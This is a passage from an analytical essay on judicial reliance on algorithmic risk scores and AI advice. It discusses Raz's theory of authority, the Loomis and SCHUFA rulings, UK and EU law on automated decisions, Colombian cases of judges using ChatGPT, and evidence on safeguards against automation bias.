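A panel of experts is probably the best of these, because it can consider the reasons as well as the result. But the two lawyers who compared judges' opinions in Pakistan agreed only 73% of the time. If experts disagree that often, a model can match one of them in most cases without convincing the others.

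The question a model was trained to answer also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the assumption that a system which predicts facts is suitable for supporting judgements about people. Whether a defendant missed court is a factual question, but whether he had a good enough excuse is partly a moral one. A model trained on answers to the factual question has not learned to answer the moral one, so it can be right nearly every time about missed court dates and still give a judge no guidance on excuses.

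### Can advice have authority over a judge?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people should normally treat an authority's instructions as binding if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following the instructions than by weighing those reasons themselves. The instructions should reflect those reasons and then replace them, so someone who accepts the authority should not add its instructions to her own list of considerations and weigh everything again.

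Simple arithmetic supports replacing one's own judgment with the adviser's, although this sounds extreme. Suppose a judge is right in 65% of yes-or-no predictions and a tool in 75%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 42% of cases, and the tool will be right in about 62% of those. If the judge sides with the tool in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 70% of the time. If she always sides with it, she will be right 75% of the time. Weighing the same facts again lowers her accuracy, on average, whenever it leads her back to her own answer.

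However, a tool's output can replace only the reasons it takes into account. Suppose that in five of every hundred cases, the judge disagrees with the tool because she knows a relevant fact it lacks, such as a credible threat in the police account. Suppose also that she is right in four of those five. If she overrides the tool in those cases and follows it in the rest, her accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. Raz also allowed that people can sometimes spot a clear mistake without redoing the whole calculation. For example, a judge who sees that the report lists someone else's convictions can reject the score even if she is not good at prediction.

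Under Raz's test, most judges have fairly strong reason to believe a tool's prediction, provided that the tool has proved more accurate in their court. They have less reason to follow its recommendation, because accurate predictions don't establish how much risk is acceptable. When a legislature sets the cut-off, as in Kentucky, judges may have a duty to follow the recommendation, but that duty comes from the legislature's authority.

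The result of the test also depends on the person. A judge should follow the tool's predictions if she predicts worse than it does, but not if she is one of the few who predict better. She can hardly apply the test to herself if her court never tells her how her overrides turned out.

In later work, Raz added that authority is justified only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. That condition protects people's freedom to run their own lives, so a judge cannot easily rely on it when deciding about someone else's life. Any good reason for her to think a case through despite having a better adviser probably comes from what she owes the defendant and the public.

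### Who answers for the decision?

One such reason is accountability. In a seminar on the Dane County research, Imai said that we may want to hold a person accountable rather than a machine, even when human decisions are worse. A judge can explain her decisions, lose an election or apologise. If she follows the software in every case, the public can still blame her, but she may be unable to explain why a particular defendant is in jail.

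The best reply is that a judge can answer for her decision to rely on the tool. A doctor who trusts a blood test does not repeat the chemistry, but should know how often the test is wrong and when it is unsuitable. The judge could explain that the tool was more accurate than judges in local tests and that nothing in the case made it unreliable. That is a better explanation than she could give for many hunches. The reply is weaker when the tool makes recommendations, since she would also have to defend the cut-off used to make them. The reply fails if the vendor keeps the tool's error rates secret.

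### Does the defendant still get a hearing?

A hearing is worth little if nothing said in it can change the result. Suppose a man's risk score is high because he missed court twice last year, and he explains that he was in hospital on both dates. If the judge has already decided to follow the score, she has not really heard him. He may also want to argue that the tool's rule is unfair to people like him, and correcting his record would not answer that objection.

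Defenders of the tool can reply that a judge can follow its predictions without ignoring him. The hospital stays are the kind of relevant fact that the tool lacks, so a judge who overrides it only for such facts should listen closely. A published formula may even be easier to contest than a judge's intuition, because his lawyer can see which items raised the score. And in some courts the hearing already has little effect on the decision, as in the mid-Atlantic city where judges usually decided beforehand.

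This reply is convincing for bail hearings that take a few minutes, but poor hearings are also a reason to improve hearings. The reply doesn't answer his complaint about the rule itself unless someone who can change the rule hears that complaint, and a judge who had to follow the tool could only pass it on.

### Would judges lose the skill to disagree?

Judges who always follow a tool get little practice at deciding without it. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about research at Harvard, describes a cycle in which people who rely too heavily on AI learn less about their subject and then depend on AI more. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from medicine. They studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced,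 and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

Some skills are arguably not worth keeping. Few people mind that accountants have lost the skill of mental arithmetic, and if most judges predict misconduct worse than a points system, practice has not helped them much. They rarely get the feedback they would need to learn from it. A court could also preserve the skill easily by having judges decide some cases before they see the advice, and later telling them how those cases turned out.

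But the tool's developers also need judges to override it sometimes. If judges jail everyone it rates as high risk, nobody will find out whether those people would have come to court, and the developers cannot correct a score that has become too harsh. Releasing some of them provides that information, so even a mistaken release can help later defendants, although a court could hardly give that as its reason for releasing someone it believed dangerous.

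## What does the law require of the human who decides, and does it work?

Legislators and courts rarely tell a judge how much weight to give an algorithm's advice. They mostly require a person to make the decision, as China does with its rule that AI may only assist. They disagree about how to tell whether a person really did. Wisconsin's highest court looked at the reasons a judge gave in one case, while the EU's highest court looked at what usually happens to people with bad scores.

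### Loomis, where a judge may consider the score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

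Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its formula secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use COMPAS.

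A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison a defendant or how severe the sentence should be. She may consider it when deciding whether the defendant can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it does not determine her decision. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that gives her the score must warn her in writing that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not intend it for sentencing.

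These limits are hard to apply. A judge who concludes that a man can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so the permitted question is very close to the forbidden one. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and cited a dictionary to distinguish the two. But a judge with several reasons for a sentence may not know which one decided it.

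The justices upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may well be right, since even Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would have had no complaint about the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But people are bad at judging what they would have done without advice, and this judge was defending his own decision.

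Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a reprinted ProPublica article, quotes Slobogin, who doubted that the limits would change much. He expected a high score to make a minimum sentence much less likely, despite the warnings to the judge. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing to hear from the company behind COMPAS, although the lawyers on both sides could say little about how the tool worked. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017, according to ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

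### SCHUFA, where the score can be the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

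A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. In her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

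The judges wanted to close a legal gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know the formula. Companies could also escape Article 22 by putting a clerk between the score and the refusal. After the ruling, a score of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

The ruling applies to criminal courts mainly by analogy, because data in criminal cases falls under a separate EU directive, which has a similar ban on solely automated decisions. The argument about the gap is also weaker for a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is public.

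### A score followed in 95% of cases

Suppose a company scores defendants for a court, and the judges' decisions match its advice in 95% of cases. *Loomis* concerned sentencing, but a court could apply its test to each of these decisions separately. If the judge cites a serious charge and a long record each time, every decision could pass, even if the agreement rate were 100%. The *SCHUFA* test concerns the overall pattern, and 95% seems close to "almost all cases".

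But the agreement rate doesn't settle whether the *SCHUFA* ruling applies either. Suppose the tool rates 900 of 1,000 people as low risk and 100 as high risk. If the judges release all 900 and half of the 100, they agree with the tool 95% of the time, but a high score leads to jail only half the time. If they jail all 100 and also 50 of the low-risk people, the agreement rate is still 95%, but every high score leads to jail. The EU court focused on what happened to people with bad scores, so its ruling is much more likely to cover the second case.

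Neither test measures influence. In the table, judges in two courts agree with the advice equally often when they see it, but researchers have also hidden it from them in some cases.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, advice shown | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement rate, advice hidden | 93% | 60% |
| **Influence** | **2 points** | **35 points** |

The advice hardly affects decisions in Court A but changes about a third of those in Court B. Judges in both could give independent reasons, and bad scores could lead to jail equally often in both, so neither legal test would necessarily distinguish the two courts. An outsider could at least collect the figures needed for the *SCHUFA* test, while the *Loomis* test depends on judges' accounts of their own reasoning.

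### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The relevant section does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases where human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The section has applied in full since February 2026.

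The Act also relaxes the rules for solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the data protection regulator, the ICO, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

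For the intelligence services, the Act uses a much weaker test. A decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer approved every output without reading it, the decisions would apparently still not count as entirely automated.

A score that officials follow in 95% of cases could pass or fail the ordinary UK test, depending on what they do before they agree with it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, says that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance defines a "decision" broadly enough to include a conclusion that may influence what someone else does. A score could fit that definition, which would bring UK law close to *SCHUFA*. In *AI and recruitment*,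 the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026.

Organisations already find the test hard to apply. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether an employer's staff are meaningfully involved if the employer itself can't tell.

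### Judicial AI under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reject their output and stay aware of automation bias. A court that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with enough training and authority. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027.

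The Act rightly names automation bias, but being aware of a bias may not remove it. Most of the junior lawyers who threw dice in Englich's experiment said the number they rolled was irrelevant, but it still changed the sentences they chose.

The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment or improve work a human has already finished, provided that they don't profile people or pose a significant risk. This is reasonable for software that polishes a ruling after the judge has decided. A supplier might also claim the exemption for software that summarizes cases, which would be much harder to justify.

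Brazil's judiciary has adopted a similar risk-based scheme. According to Ferrari and colleagues, it goes beyond oversight by forbidding some uses, such as predicting reoffending from someone's personality traits.

### Colombia, where the order of events mattered

In 2022 a Colombian mother sued her autistic son's health insurer, which had refused to waive his medical fees or pay for transport to therapy. The judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT 3.5 legal questions and copied its answers into the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court then had to consider whether a judge or an AI had decided the case.

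The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found that the judge, not ChatGPT, had decided the case, because the judge's ruling set out its position, the law and the relevant precedent, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to care, before mentioning ChatGPT. The justices criticised the judge for falling short on transparency and responsibility, but not on privacy, since none of the boy's personal data was entered into the chatbot. They also set out 12 principles for the judiciary, including human control and verification, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance.

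Requiring judges to decide before consulting AI is sensible, but the layout of a ruling is weak evidence that they did. A judge could ask a chatbot first and then write an analysis that looks independent.

Colombia's Supreme Court dealt with a more troubling draft in a criminal case. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft was signed, already stated conclusions about the defendant's guilt, and showed signs that generative AI had structured the analysis of the evidence. The trial court said it had uploaded the file by mistake. The justices still sent the case to another judge because the draft cast doubt on the trial court's neutrality, and they might have done the same if a clerk had written it.

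### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that such policies can make matters worse. Lawmakers worry that a tool is inaccurate or biased, so they require an official to check its output. The official can't reliably spot the tool's mistakes and may add some of her own. But the requirement reassures people, so the agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who built or bought the tool.

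*Loomis* closely fits this description. The justices listed serious doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, then responded by telling judges to be careful.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects of them. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopts it.

Defenders of oversight can point to Dane County, where the judge appears to have imposed fewer unnecessary cash bail orders than the tool would have alone. They can also say that judges, unlike participants in most laboratory studies, get help from a defence lawyer. This shows that oversight can work in some courts, but it isn't enough for a legislature to assume it will.

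Another reply is that human control has value even if it catches no errors, because a defendant should be able to address someone who can answer for the decision. Green could accept this and still object that most of these rules are justified as a way to catch errors. A legislature that wants accountability should say so, and shouldn't treat a judge's signature as evidence that the tool is safe.

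The hardest objection for Green to answer is that he places the burden of proof only on the new system. Judges don't have to show that their unaided decisions are good, and in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than a simple algorithm. Waiting for proof could leave a bad existing system in place for years. Even so, his demand for evidence about oversight is reasonable, and researchers have already tested several safeguards.

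### Warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the *Loomis* warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at identifying who would reoffend.

Plainer language made little difference. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for accuracy, participants followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. Judges may respond differently. Courts may still be tempted to rely on warnings, whether or not they work, because they are so inexpensive.

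### Recording a view before seeing the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They spent no more time on the task but found the advice less useful.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, including having them answer first. The 199 online participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best.

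Deciding first therefore seems to weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad. That is acceptable if the tool is no better than the judge, but a serious drawback if the tool is much more accurate. Deciding first may also take longer in court than it did for the radiologists, because a bail judge has to read a file rather than look at an image. But a time-stamped note of the judge's provisional view would give an appeal court much better evidence than the Colombian justices had.

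### Showing predictions without recommendations

The closest test in real courts comes from Kentucky, where judges became more lenient after a law added recommendations to the risk levels they already received.

An experiment by Adam and colleagues (2022), *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased model recommended the police, both groups sent them more often to African American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

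This safeguard costs almost nothing to run, but it also removes recommendations that do some good. Kentucky's legislators wanted judges to release more people, and a prediction alone would not have conveyed that. Courts would also need to avoid labels such as "high risk", which are partly recommendations.

### Hiding the advice in a random sample

Dane County's trial shows that a working court can hide advice in randomly chosen cases, but the trial covered only one tool and very few officials. Hiding the advice shows whether the other safeguards are working, although it doesn't directly protect anyone.

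A large court can hide the advice in far fewer than half of its cases and still get a useful estimate. Dane County's nearly even split of 1,891 cases gave a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Assuming similar agreement rates, a court with 10,000 cases a year could hide the advice in only 500 and get a standard error of about 2.1 points, because the other 9,500 cases would make up for the small number without advice.

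However, a judge with 400 cases would see only 20 without advice, far too few to measure her individually. The 500 defendants might also object, with good reason if the advice is known to help. In Dane County the advice made no detectable difference to outcomes, so hiding it was easy to defend. Hiding a case summary would make more work for the judge, who would have to read the whole file.

### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

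Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a year, and its officials override the tool in 40 of them. If managers review only the overrides, as the Polish rule on written reasons encouraged them to, they will never find a case in which an official accepted bad advice. They could instead review the 40 overrides and a random 40 of the 960 cases in which officials followed the tool. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 80 would take 40 hours.

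If four of those 40 agreements turned out to be wrong, the office would probably have about 96 wrong agreements a year, more than twice its total number of overrides. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but even 30 would be worth knowing about.

The best evidence for auditing decisions in which the human agreed with the AI is indirect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. An audit that includes agreements creates a similar expectation, but if it covers only overrides, people have to answer only for disagreeing.

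Reviewers should assess each case before they see the advice, because the advice may sway them too. Judges would have reason to object if the people who decide their promotions saw the results, because the audit could then become another way to control judges, like the monitoring described in China. A court could avoid this by publishing only its overall error rate.

### Telling the parties

Disclosing AI advice to the lawyers in a case lets the people with the strongest reason to check it see it. Lawyers spotted the errors in the two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025, which shows that such checks can work, but not how often they do. The Dane County study doesn't show how often either, because both lawyers could see the printout along with the judge. A court could measure this by giving judges an AI summary in every case and sharing it with the lawyers in a random half, then counting how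 many mistakes the lawyers correct and how many rulings change.

The lawyers' time would be the main cost, and people without a lawyer would benefit least. Disclosure also has to include enough detail for people to dispute the result. SCHUFA told OQ her score but not the factors and weights behind it, so she had little she could dispute.
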